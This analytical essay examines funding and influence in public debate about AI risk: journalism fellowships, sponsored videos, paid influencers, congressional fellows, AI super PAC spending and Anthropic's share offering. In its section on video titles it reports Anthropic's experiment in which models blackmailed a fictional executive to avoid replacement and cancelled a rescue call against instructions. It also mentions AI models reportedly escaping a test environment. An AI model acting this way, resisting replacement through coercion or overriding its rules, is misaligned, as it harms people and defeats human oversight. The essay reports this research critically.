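But if knowledge were the main reason for their higher estimates of danger, people's estimates should converge once they share what they know. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, tested this in 2023. It brought together people who were worried about AI catastrophe and sceptics, most of whom had excellent forecasting records, and had them spend eight weeks examining each other's arguments. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.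 By the end, each side understood the other much better, but their medians still differed by a factor of more than 150.

The institute had picked these people because they disagreed, so they may have been unusually stubborn. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the summit's guests know some fact that would persuade everyone else. The guests are probably better informed, but selection probably accounts for most of the gap in risk estimates. The 5% estimate may still be wrong, because most of the researchers who gave it had never worked on the question, and those who replied were a selected group too.

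### When many voices share one source

Averaging many people's estimates cancels out their independent errors but not the errors they share. If the errors of n people have a correlation of ρ, their average is only as reliable as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent people. Suppose that half of the variation in each guest's error comes from things they have in common, such as the same essays, friends and conferences. Then ρ is 0.5, and the average of the 59 guests' estimates is about as reliable as that of two independent forecasters. If ρ were only 0.1, it would be about as reliable as that of nine.

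Repeated meetings can raise the correlation. One critic of the summit's survey said this happens when organisers choose guests partly for their outlook, give them memos by prominent people who share it, poll them, and then report that the field's leaders agree. The critic's example was the risk that a small group could use AI to seize power. Widely read memos had urged more work on this risk, and 43 of the 59 guests then said it deserved more resources.

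An organiser replied that many guests had probably completed the survey before reading the memos, and that attendees' own votes had soon decided which memos were prominent. The guests also leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing a takeover by AI itself, the field's most famous worry. People who were only repeating their community's long-standing views would not have answered that way, though people repeating its newest memos might have.

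Outsiders face a similar problem when the same people appear in different places. The Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement in May 2023, had become a partner of the British Taskforce by September and was a guest at Bletchley in November. Bengio signed the statement and advised the Taskforce, and his Montreal institute was on the guest list. A minister could easily have taken the statement, the Taskforce and the summit as three separate signs that experts were worried, although all three came partly from the same small group.

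A more varied guest list would help, but it wouldn't necessarily lower the risk estimates. Another commenter on the survey suggested judging such a meeting by whether it invites the strongest critics of its consensus, and listed groups the organisers might have neglected. These included academic machine learning researchers, many of whom think the risk is small, but also Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute and the campaigners for a pause, who think it is much higher than 25%.

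## Paying for journalism and online video about AI risk

A private meeting reaches a few dozen people who already work on AI risk. Donors who want to reach millions can pay reporters or video makers, whose work already has an audience. AI safety donors fund both, and so do AI companies and their investors, usually to promote the opposite message.

### The Tarbell Center

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism has trained reporters and placed them in newsrooms since 2022. Fellows take a three-month remote course, then spend nine months at a news outlet. Tarbell pays their salaries of $75,000 to $120,000, or up to $135,000 for the most experienced, according to the Tarbell Center's *Fellowship*. The programme had seven fellows in 2024 and 16 in 2025, at outlets including Bloomberg, TIME, NBC News and the Guardian, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping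 coverage of their pet issue*.

Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, lists about $26 million in gifts since 2022. Coefficient Giving supplied 89% of that, an even larger share than it supplies to the field as a whole. Jaan Tallinn gave 8% and FLI less than 1%.

Tarbell promises what its director, Cillian Crosson, calls two firewalls, one between donors and Tarbell's work and the other between Tarbell and the newsrooms (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*). Fellows answer to editors at their host outlet. Tarbell names every donor who gives more than $10,000 and asks newsrooms to disclose its support.

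NBC News was late to disclose who had helped pay for one of its reporters. In autumn 2025 its Tarbell fellow reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. One of the groups in the story was FLI, which had given Tarbell $150,000. NBC added a disclosure after OpenAI complained privately about who had paid the reporter, according to *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025). OpenAI objected to the funding, not the facts, but the objection was fair because readers should know when a group in a story has helped to pay for the reporter.

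People at Bloomberg, NBC and the Verge's parent company told Tani that their own editors supervised the fellows. Tani thought the fellows had produced real scoops, some critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI. But he advised editors to think twice before accepting reporters paid by a group with a point of view. His outlet, Semafor, had taken a fellow earlier that year and ended the arrangement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work.

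### What the fellows write

The Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet, reviewed the 2025 fellows' articles and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics. It also cited articles on deepfakes, cheating, bias in AI models, chatbots that encourage self-harm, and data centres' energy use. Several of those topics are standard concerns of the AI ethics field, and few have much to do with extinction.

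The Washington Examiner did not compare the fellows with other AI reporters at the same outlets, who may well choose the same subjects. A fair comparison would pair each fellow with a colleague on the same desk over the same nine months, and have readers sort their stories by topic and tone without knowing who wrote them. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research made an informal comparison, writing that fellows who interviewed him had usually read the paper in question, asked critical questions and made fewer factual errors than the average journalist he deals with. He was recommending a $10,000 donation to Tarbell at the time, so he is hardly a neutral judge.

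Three kinds of influence would remain even with perfect firewalls. First, Tarbell interviews applicants before the newsrooms do, and says it looks for journalistic skill and an understanding of AI rather than particular views. Second, it chooses the lecturers for the three-month course. Third, it pays only for reporting on AI, so an outlet that is cutting staff can keep an AI reporter more cheaply than a housing reporter. The Examiner points out that NBC took on its fellow a month before announcing large layoffs.

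The effect can outlast the placement. The Tarbell Center says that 42% of former fellows have moved into journalism jobs at leading outlets, though those outlets might have hired AI reporters anyway. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews charities for AI safety donors, liked Tarbell but wasn't sure the world needed more of it, since technology reporting was growing without help.

Tarbell also publishes Transformer, the news site that quoted researchers comparing work on scheming to the ape-language experiments. AI safety donors therefore pay for a publication that has published some sharp criticism of their field.

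Tarbell is now shifting its money from individual reporters to whole projects. Over four years it had committed about $400,000 in reporting grants, none larger than $20,000. By the end of 2027 it plans to spend $10 million, mostly in grants of $50,000 to $500,000. The first grant, of $480,000, goes to *Machine Gods*, an NPR video podcast by the technology journalists Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, and another $250,000 goes to an NPR desk that covers AI, money and power. Roose said that Tarbell had not interfered when Newton worked with it before. But a desk's editors will want their grant renewed, so they have more reason than a fellow, who leaves after nine months, to guess what the funder would like. Tarbell's priorities, as listed in Abu-Fadel, include the influence of AI companies and their political allies but not the influence of AI safety donors.

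### Other money in newsrooms

OpenAI also funds journalism. It pays for four of Axios's local newsrooms, according to Nieman Lab's *OpenAI will fund four Axios Local newsrooms* (2025), though Axios's chief executive would only call the sum significant. With Microsoft, it also pays for AI fellows at local newspapers through the Lenfest Institute, a journalism charity. In September 2026 it promised Lenfest another $10 million, half of it in credits for its own products, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*. Tarbell's new fund is the same size, but OpenAI describes the Lenfest fellows' work as helping newspapers to use AI and stay in business, so their job is not to report on AI. The money is more likely to affect coverage by making publishers depend on a company their reporters must investigate.

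The Pulitzer Center, a journalism nonprofit, supports reporting closer to the AI ethics field's concerns. In *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* (2026), the center introduces nine journalists who will investigate subjects such as surveillance and government use of algorithms, and accuses technology companies of "pushing inevitability and extinction narratives". Each fellow gets up to $25,000, so all nine together could cost less than half of Tarbell's grant to one podcast.

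Some outlets take money from more than one side. The Seattle Times is a Tarbell partner and was among the first newspapers to get a Lenfest fellow.

### Renting an audience

*Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, an April 2026 Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes how AI safety groups began recruiting video makers. The Post has a content partnership with OpenAI, and the Inquirer has ties to the company through a Lenfest fellow it hosts.

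Groups that campaign on AI risk pay established YouTube channels to reach more people than they can through their own. ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026 across all the videos on its own channel. One paid collaboration with an established YouTuber drew 1.6 million, about 200 times as many, and an episode of the science series SciShow that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million.

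Most of those people came for the presenter and would have watched an episode about something else, so ControlAI's payment made AI risk more prominent to an existing audience. SciShow's Hank Green told the Post that he leans towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us", though he takes the opposing views seriously. View counts don't measure whether anyone was persuaded. Measuring that takes an experiment in which randomly assigned groups see different messages.

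FLI plans to spend $100,000 a month on AI safety videos and similar projects, according to its application form, and had funded 30 of them by April 2026. That would be $1.2 million a year, about a fifth of what it spent on media and outreach in 2025.

The Frame Fellowship gives experienced video makers eight weeks of support, on condition that 60% of what they publish in that time is about AI's effects on society. The videos don't have to reach a particular conclusion, and those about automation at work count towards the 60% as much as those about catastrophe. One fellow, Janet Oganah, mostly discusses AI and jobs, and about 70% of her audience are women. The advice at the closing event focused more on catastrophe. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the research nonprofit Palisade, said that when he dropped the technical vocabulary and told strangers in bars, "I think we might all die," they became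 interested.

### "Blackmail" and "murder"

At the same event Drew Spartz, whose YouTube channel Species has more than 300,000 subscribers, described a video about an experiment by Anthropic. The video flopped with "blackmail" in its title. Spartz changed the word to "murder", because of a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

Anthropic published the experiment in June 2025. Its researchers gave 16 models from several companies control of an invented firm's email account. In the main scenario, emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of trials. The researchers had deliberately left the model few other ways to protect itself, and they reported no such behaviour in real use. *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu about who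 profits from fear of AI, complains that headlines reported the 96% figure without those conditions.

The murder came from a second scenario, which Anthropic called less realistic. The executive was trapped in a server room with too little oxygen and a lethal temperature, and the model could cancel the automatic call for help. The model's instructions forbade cancelling the call in a real emergency. Most of the models cancelled it at least some of the time.

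So Spartz had a basis for the word "murder", since a person who knowingly cancelled a rescue to keep a job could well face a murder charge. But his change moved the emphasis from the main result to the most contrived one. A viewer who sees "murder" in a title will probably imagine a victim, and there was none, because the researchers had made up the executive, the firm and the emergency. "Blackmail" had the same fault, though it is a less serious crime. I think the new title was a defensible description of what the models did in the test, but misleading about what had happened in the world.

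Of these cases, this episode is the clearest sign that drama attracts viewers, because only the video's title changed. However, the evidence is Spartz's own account, and videos sometimes take off late for other reasons. Showing each title to a random half of the viewers would have shown whether the new title caused the increase in views.

The reward in this case came from viewers. Long before AI safety donors existed, newspapers learned that frightening headlines sell, and the Washington Examiner cites studies showing that negative headlines draw more readers. Donors can strengthen this incentive if they judge projects by views per dollar, because the maker of the "murder" video then gets the next grant instead of the maker of the "blackmail" video. A funder could avoid this by checking whether a title matches the research before counting the video's views.

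### Industry's influencers

Groups that oppose strict AI regulation also hire video makers. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes Wired's report that a marketing agency working for Build American AI offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for one TikTok video presenting Chinese AI as a threat. Build American AI's parent super PAC takes money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, among others. Wired's reporter learned of the offer when the agency pitched it to her.

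The largest set of examples comes from Model Republic, a publication of the Midas Project, which campaigns against misconduct by AI companies. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in November 2026, identified more than 80 people on X who had probably been paid to promote articles about AI. The evidence is that each link they posted led to the article through a tracking address that carried a code for the influencer and the campaign. That address appears to belong to Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays influencers for each click or sign-up.

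Of at least two dozen campaigns about AI, only three promoted an article urging caution. Most of the others attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" or defended the sale of advanced chips to China. Most of the posts didn't disclose that they were paid for, though one was marked as an advertisement and named Build American AI. Other campaigns promoted articles by an adviser to Innovation Council Action, a group with links to David Sacks. According to Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*, the group also planned to spend over $100 million on the midterm elections. A tracking code identifies the agency but not its client, so the evidence that somebody paid is stronger than the evidence that any particular company did. Urban Legend declined to comment.

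At least one similar offer has been reported from the side that warns about AI risk. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, who has a large YouTube audience, said in September 2026 that a lobbying group had offered her a high fee to warn that AI would destroy humanity. The group had already written the script, including which papers she should cite and the fear she should show, and she refused. Huxiu, which recounts this, says the group would not reveal who was funding it, so nobody can connect the offer to any known AI safety donor.

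### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic because it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached far more people than any of the paid videos.

| Message | Paid promotion | Views |
|---|---|---|
| All videos on ControlAI's own channel, 2025 and 2026 | No | about 8,000 |
| ControlAI's paid collaboration | Yes | 1.6 million |
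| ControlAI's sponsored SciShow episode | Yes | 1.8 million |
| Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI, May 2024 | No | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic, February 2026 | No | about 1 million in two days |
| Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, September 2026 | No | 173 million by 25 September |

The table makes the resignations look more widely viewed than they were, compared with the YouTube videos, because X counts a view whenever a post appears on someone's screen, while a YouTube viewer has to start the video. The three resignations can fairly be compared with one another. Leike was more senior than Coxon and wrote something very similar, but Coxon's posts had about 28 times as many views.

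Coxon lost money by leaving two months before he would have received his stock options, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. The AGI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) nevertheless sees a planned campaign. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, he accepts that Coxon's fear is sincere, but says that Coxon had held it since before he joined either company and chose his moment with help from an effective altruist network.

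If Goertzel is right, newspapers were wrong to present Coxon as a programmer who had suddenly become frightened of his own work. A network could also have spread the posts in the first hours. But this does not explain the 173 million views well, because the same network had good reason to promote Leike and Sharma too.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, attributes most of the difference to timing. Between Sharma's resignation and Coxon's, a majority of Americans had turned against new data centres, largely over electricity bills. In July two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped from a test environment, and more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had asked the US government to support ways of pacing development. Three of Coxon's colleagues at Anthropic also publicly backed him, including Evan Hubinger, who put the risk of extinction within a decade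 above 10%.

Lichtenberg's other, less flattering explanation is what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more believable because they keep hearing it, and repeat it for the same reason. Something as trivial as who shared a post first can start one. Cascades can spread false warnings as easily as true ones, so Coxon's audience is not evidence that he was right.

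Paid videos may have helped prepare that audience, since FLI had been funding them for about a year, but I doubt they did much. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, had found that the public ranked extinction last among its worries about AI. Opposition to data centres grew out of local complaints that arose without help from AI safety donors. Campaigners did benefit from the attention afterwards. A week after resigning, Coxon was due to appear at an event with Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, according to Curi (2026) in *Scoop*.

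### The attacks that followed

Critics soon began accusing Coxon and others who warn about AI of running a paid influence campaign. In the Model Republic article *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Tyler Johnston (2026) tried to find out who was making the accusation. Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect over 10,000 posts on X, picked out dozens of accounts spreading the attacks, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", criticising the testing nonprofit METR, and saying that existing liability law made regulation unnecessary.

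All nine had circulated before Coxon resigned and rose sharply just after. Many of the most active accounts had ties to the White House, Andreessen Horowitz, Innovation Council Action or Leading the Future, the super PAC behind Build American AI. Others had no known connection to the industry, and a few left-wing critics dismissed the fear of AI as the industry's own hype. President Trump also posted that fears of AI taking over the world were a hoax.

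Johnston concludes that the accusation of running a funded campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets". He has shown that people with money at stake were prominent in the backlash, but not that anyone paid them to post, and investors in AI companies have reason to oppose regulation of those companies without being paid. The simultaneous rise is also weak evidence of coordination, because any big news story makes thousands of people post in the same week. The tracking links that Model Republic reported in November are much better evidence of payment, but they concern other campaigns, few of which were about Coxon.

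His method also had no comparison group. He searched for attacks and then looked at who had made them. If he had searched for posts praising Coxon, he would probably have found many employees of groups that Coefficient Giving funds, and most of them would have been sincere as well.

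## Paid policy staff and election spending in the United States

Members of the US Congress depend on staff and outside experts to tell them what the government could do about AI. Donors fund some of these staff and experts. AI companies and investors also spent heavily on the 2026 midterm elections to influence who would sit in Congress.

### Horizon's fellows

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington nonprofit, places specialists in AI and biosecurity in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows (Bordelon 2023, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*). According to a passage of the article quoted in The New American, a conservative magazine, the three senators then leading work on AI legislation for Majority Leader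 Chuck Schumer each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licences for AI developers, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI.

Bordelon described a network pushing policymakers to put "AI apocalypse at the top of the agenda", which could crowd out other worries and help the leading AI companies. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest because the fellows worked on policies their funder had an interest in. He also described them as the AI industry's staff, which is only partly fair, since a foundation was paying them.

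Horizon replied that it picks fellows without regard to their ideology and that the programme is "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals", according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Even if that is true, there may still be a selection effect. People who think advanced AI is a fad rarely apply to spend a year on AI policy, so choosing fairly among the applicants would still send Congress people who take the subject seriously.

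There is little evidence that the fellows changed what their hosts did. In May 2024 Schumer and the same three senators published their plan for AI, best known for its request for $32 billion a year in research funding. The plan disappointed both groups worried about catastrophe and groups worried about discrimination. Blumenthal's licensing proposal never became law. But a fellow might have changed a senator's questions at a hearing, or stopped a bad clause, without outsiders knowing. A fair test would compare offices that hosted a fellow with offices that asked for one but did not get one.

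The programme may matter more later, because some of its fellows will presumably become senior officials. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which encourages donations to Horizon, reports that every fellow who had finished the programme had stayed in policy or public service.

Outside groups were funding congressional staff long before Horizon existed. Since 1973 the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) and other scientific societies have placed scientists in Congress, usually for a year. In December 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were also helping to fund six AI fellows whom the AAAS had placed in the Senate. Offices accept such help because their budgets are small and specialists are expensive.

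The companies have a plainer conflict of interest, because they would have to obey any law the fellows helped to write. Horizon's problem is that it relied heavily on one foundation with a settled view of which technologies are most dangerous. By contrast, the AAAS sends Congress chemists, ecologists and engineers paid by dozens of societies, so its programme as a whole does little to promote any single concern.

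### RAND and the executive order

Open Philanthropy also paid for research that officials read. In 2023 it gave RAND, a think tank that works mostly for the US government, $5.5 million to study risks from advanced AI and $10 million to study biosecurity, according to Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023). The grants were small compared with RAND's annual income of several hundred million dollars, but large enough to build a group of specialists.

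That October President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Politico later reported that RAND had helped to draft it. Of all the policy grants, RAND's are the most likely to have changed a rule. RAND responded that government departments were already worried about catastrophic risks and had asked it for analysis. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had worked on technology policy in Biden's White House, so officials would probably have consulted him without the grants. They might have received less detailed advice, because he would have had fewer AI specialists. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

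### Who gave the election money

The largest AI super PAC, Leading the Future, started in August 2025. It wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Public First Action, its main opponent, wants stronger safeguards and opposes federal attempts to freeze state laws without such safeguards. Each group funds one super PAC that supports Democrats and another that supports Republicans.

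The sums below come from news reports of individual gifts and from *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), which uses federal filings where they exist.

| | Leading the Future | Public First Action |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known gifts | Andreessen Horowitz, $50 million; its founders Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million | Anthropic, $40 million |
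| Passed to its Democratic super PAC | $20 million | $15.4 million |
| Passed to its Republican super PAC | $20 million | $7.9 million |

In early 2026, Leading the Future said that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, NOTUS (2026) reported. The filings for 2025 showed $50.8 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). The rest may have been promises, or gifts to affiliated nonprofits that do not have to name their donors. Recorded gifts reached $125 million later in 2026, after Andreessen and Horowitz had given more.

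Public First Action is a nonprofit of that kind. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while "vast resources" went to opponents of regulation, according to WYSU (2026), a public radio station. The company later doubled the sum. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that also supports AI regulation, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*.

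*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go towards elections. Yet Public First Action, which received Anthropic's gifts, has passed $24.3 million to super PACs, including $1 million to one that works with both parties. If the condition covers both gifts, somebody else supplied that money, and the public cannot see who. The condition also restricts less than it seems to, because a nonprofit that can pay its staff and lobbyists with Anthropic's money has more of its other income left to spend on elections.

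The biggest known donor on the AI safety side in these elections was an AI company, not a foundation. Molly White, an independent researcher who tracks technology money in politics, told NPR that the fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic".

Guardrails Alliance, a smaller super PAC that also wants stronger rules, describes itself as a group of workers and activists. *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reports that the group opposed candidates from both parties in competitive districts.

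AI companies and a few executives and investors had given over $180 million to political groups by late September, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to figures from White's tracker reported in Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). So less than half of the money given appears as spending on particular candidates. Some of the rest was unspent, and some paid for other things, such as Public First Action's $15 million campaign to persuade conservatives that AI needs safeguards.

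The filings also don't show what some of the money was spent on. Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis. A watchdog group says this breaks the disclosure rules, because the public sees a payment to an unknown company instead of a payment for an advertisement.

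### Advertisements about other things

Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the advertisements often did not mention AI. Leading the Future funded one such advertisement praising a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", Trump's movement, and another praising a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Public First's super PACs also funded two that did not mention AI, which supported a Republican and a Democrat in Texas with opposite messages about Trump.

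AI did come up in some campaigns. In Kansas, a conservative group called Alliance for a Better Future praised AI and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate it "for their benefit". In the South Carolina Senate race, the Democrat, Annie Andrews, called her opponent, Darline Graham, "Data Center Darline", which was the race's most memorable line about AI and one that no donor paid for.

Both networks had a practical reason to advertise on subjects other than AI. Voters give an advertisement only seconds of attention, and most already have strong feelings about Trump. Leading the Future had another reason, because its cause was unpopular. In an NBC News poll quoted by Common Dreams, a left-wing news site, 56% of respondents had a negative view of AI. The journalist Ryan Cooper, also quoted by the site, predicted that the super PAC's advertisements would attack its enemies on unrelated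 subjects.

Campaigns like these can elect a lawmaker without making any claim about AI more prominent, but news about the money brought such claims more attention. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that the industry's fundraising had "made the technology a more visible issue for voters". To cover billionaires fighting over Congress, reporters had to explain what the billionaires disagreed about.

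### The primary in New York

The clearest case is the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th district. One candidate was Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, New York's law on the safety of advanced AI. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million, which is 42% of what the two networks spent on primaries.

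Bores came second, although his supporters had nearly twice as much AI money as his opponents. Leading the Future had defeated the author of a law it disliked, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and agreed with Bores about much of that law. Bores said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". He is not a neutral judge, but a state legislator's views on AI regulation would probably not have become national news if nobody had spent millions of dollars to defeat him.

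### Brockman's second gift

The super PAC Leading the Future told The New York Times in February 2026 that Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna would give it another $25 million by the end of March, but the money never arrived. In June Brockman told OpenAI's staff that they had "no plans to donate more at this time", and that he felt terrible about how much of a distraction the super PAC had become. The public learned of this only at the end of September, as Stan (2026) recounts in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*.

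Brockman had called the first gift personal, but OpenAI employees criticised it as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. Ten days before his message, OpenAI had announced that no outside political group spoke for it. In July a group of employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for Guardrails Alliance, which claimed that pressure from inside and outside the company had changed Brockman's mind. His message makes that plausible, but he had also said in May that he disagreed with some of the super PAC's spending, so pressure may not have been the only reason.

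The employees' money was less than 1% of the gift that Leading the Future lost. A donor who runs a company has colleagues who can embarrass him or leave. Andreessen and Horowitz, who run an investment firm, kept giving.

### The November results

After the New York primary the networks became more cautious. By late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to Sledge. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. In October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

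Democrats won control of both houses of Congress. The table shows seven of the races with AI money, using figures from *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

| Race | AI money for the Republican | AI money against the Republican | Republican's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future, $4.1 million | | Lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $1 million | | Lost |
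| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 | | Lost |
| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First, $960,000 (primary) | | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future, $509,000 (primary) | Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 | Lost |
| Colorado, 8th district | | Public First, $600,000 | Lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First, $263,000 (primary) | | Won |

Stan gives a higher figure for South Carolina, $4.8 million. The Republican lost six of the seven races, regardless of which AI group had helped or opposed them. Public First's candidate lost in Alabama, and the incumbent it opposed lost in Colorado. A reader could have guessed most of the table just from knowing that Democrats had a very good night.

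### Why wins and losses prove little

Super PACs often advertise how many of their candidates win. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC on which Leading the Future modelled itself, said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races in 2026. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), White found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races, about one more than would be expected from picking candidates at random.

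It makes sense for groups to back favourites, because a lawmaker who was always going to win may still be grateful for the help, and each safe win improves the group's record. Leading the Future put most of its general election money into safe seats, so it could have had an impressive record in November without changing any results.

Losses are also hard to interpret. Groups that want to change results spend most where they expect a close race, so they will lose often even if their advertisements work. Graham might have lost South Carolina by more without the $4 million.

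Field experiments, in which campaigns contact some randomly chosen voters and not others, are better evidence. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 40 of them and ran nine more. Their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising do not, on average, change whom Americans choose in a general election, because most voters follow their party. They found that persuasion was more likely to work in primaries, where all the candidates belong to the same party. If the same is true of AI money, the networks were right to spend most of it before November. Even so, Fortune (2026) found after 35 elections that AI companies were getting very little in return.

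The money could also influence legislators by scaring them, an effect that election results would not show. A state legislator who saw $8.1 million spent against Bores might decide not to propose a similar law, and no one would hear about it, just as no one hears about a criticism that a researcher drops to protect a grant. Fairshake gained much of its influence in this way. White thinks Fairshake's defeats have weakened that influence, and Leading the Future, with just over $20 million left, now has the same problem.

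Public opinion on AI had moved before most of the general election spending. Common Dreams cites a Heatmap News poll in which Americans opposed data centres by 71% to 21%, a swing of 49 points from an almost even split a year earlier. On election day, voters decided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits this anger with helping Democrats in several important races. Supporters of regulation benefited from it, but the local measures were about buildings near voters' homes.

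## Anthropic and the money made from AI companies

Anthropic builds some of the world's most capable AI models, and its leaders warn that such models could lead to human extinction. It is also the largest known donor on the AI safety side of the 2026 elections. Some of its first investors also fund groups that test or criticise it, and its employees will soon be rich enough to do the same. If money determines which claims about AI risk people hear, Anthropic's critics should be among the first to stop criticising it.

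### Investors, staff and relatives

Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. According to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), they left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Most of their early hires came from the AI safety field, and many were effective altruists.

Jaan Tallinn led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in May 2021 and became an observer on its board, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an anonymous newsletter article. The newsletter makes at least one large error, putting Coefficient Giving's grants to all causes at about a twentieth of the real figure, but Tallinn's investment is well known. Sam Bankman-Fried's companies invested about $500 million in 2022, and FTX's administrators later sold those shares to repay FTX customers.

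Dustin Moskovitz was another early investor. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so as not to profit personally. The nonprofit will still have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

The personal ties are older than the company. Dario Amodei wrote about his own donations on GiveWell's blog in 2010. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, is married to Daniela Amodei and joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025. The newsletter found no evidence that he had influenced the foundation's grants from Anthropic.

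The overlap is probably closest at SaferAI, a nonprofit that scores AI companies on their safety practices. Tallinn is its main funder, and an Anthropic researcher advises it on technical projects, including the scoring method. Anthropic consistently ranks first. But SaferAI has also cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 out of 5 to the equivalent of 1.7, and an investor trying to protect his shares would be unlikely to fund that. First place is still useful to a company that advertises its caution, and SaferAI has published no conflict-of-interest policy that would show how it handles the connection.

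### The offering and the pledges

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in a first public offering. That price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion. The first three rows below use $87.64, the share price four days after trading began. OpenAI has not yet listed, so the last row uses a private valuation.

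| Money | Approximate value | Who decides where it goes | When it can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, 5% of its shares | $74 billion | Anthropic | No timetable yet |
| Employees' pledged shares and the company's matching gifts | $70 billion | The employees | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| 80% of the seven founders' shares | $118 billion | Each founder | In stages by November 2027 |
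| The OpenAI Foundation's 26% of OpenAI | $130 billion | The foundation | It is already giving |

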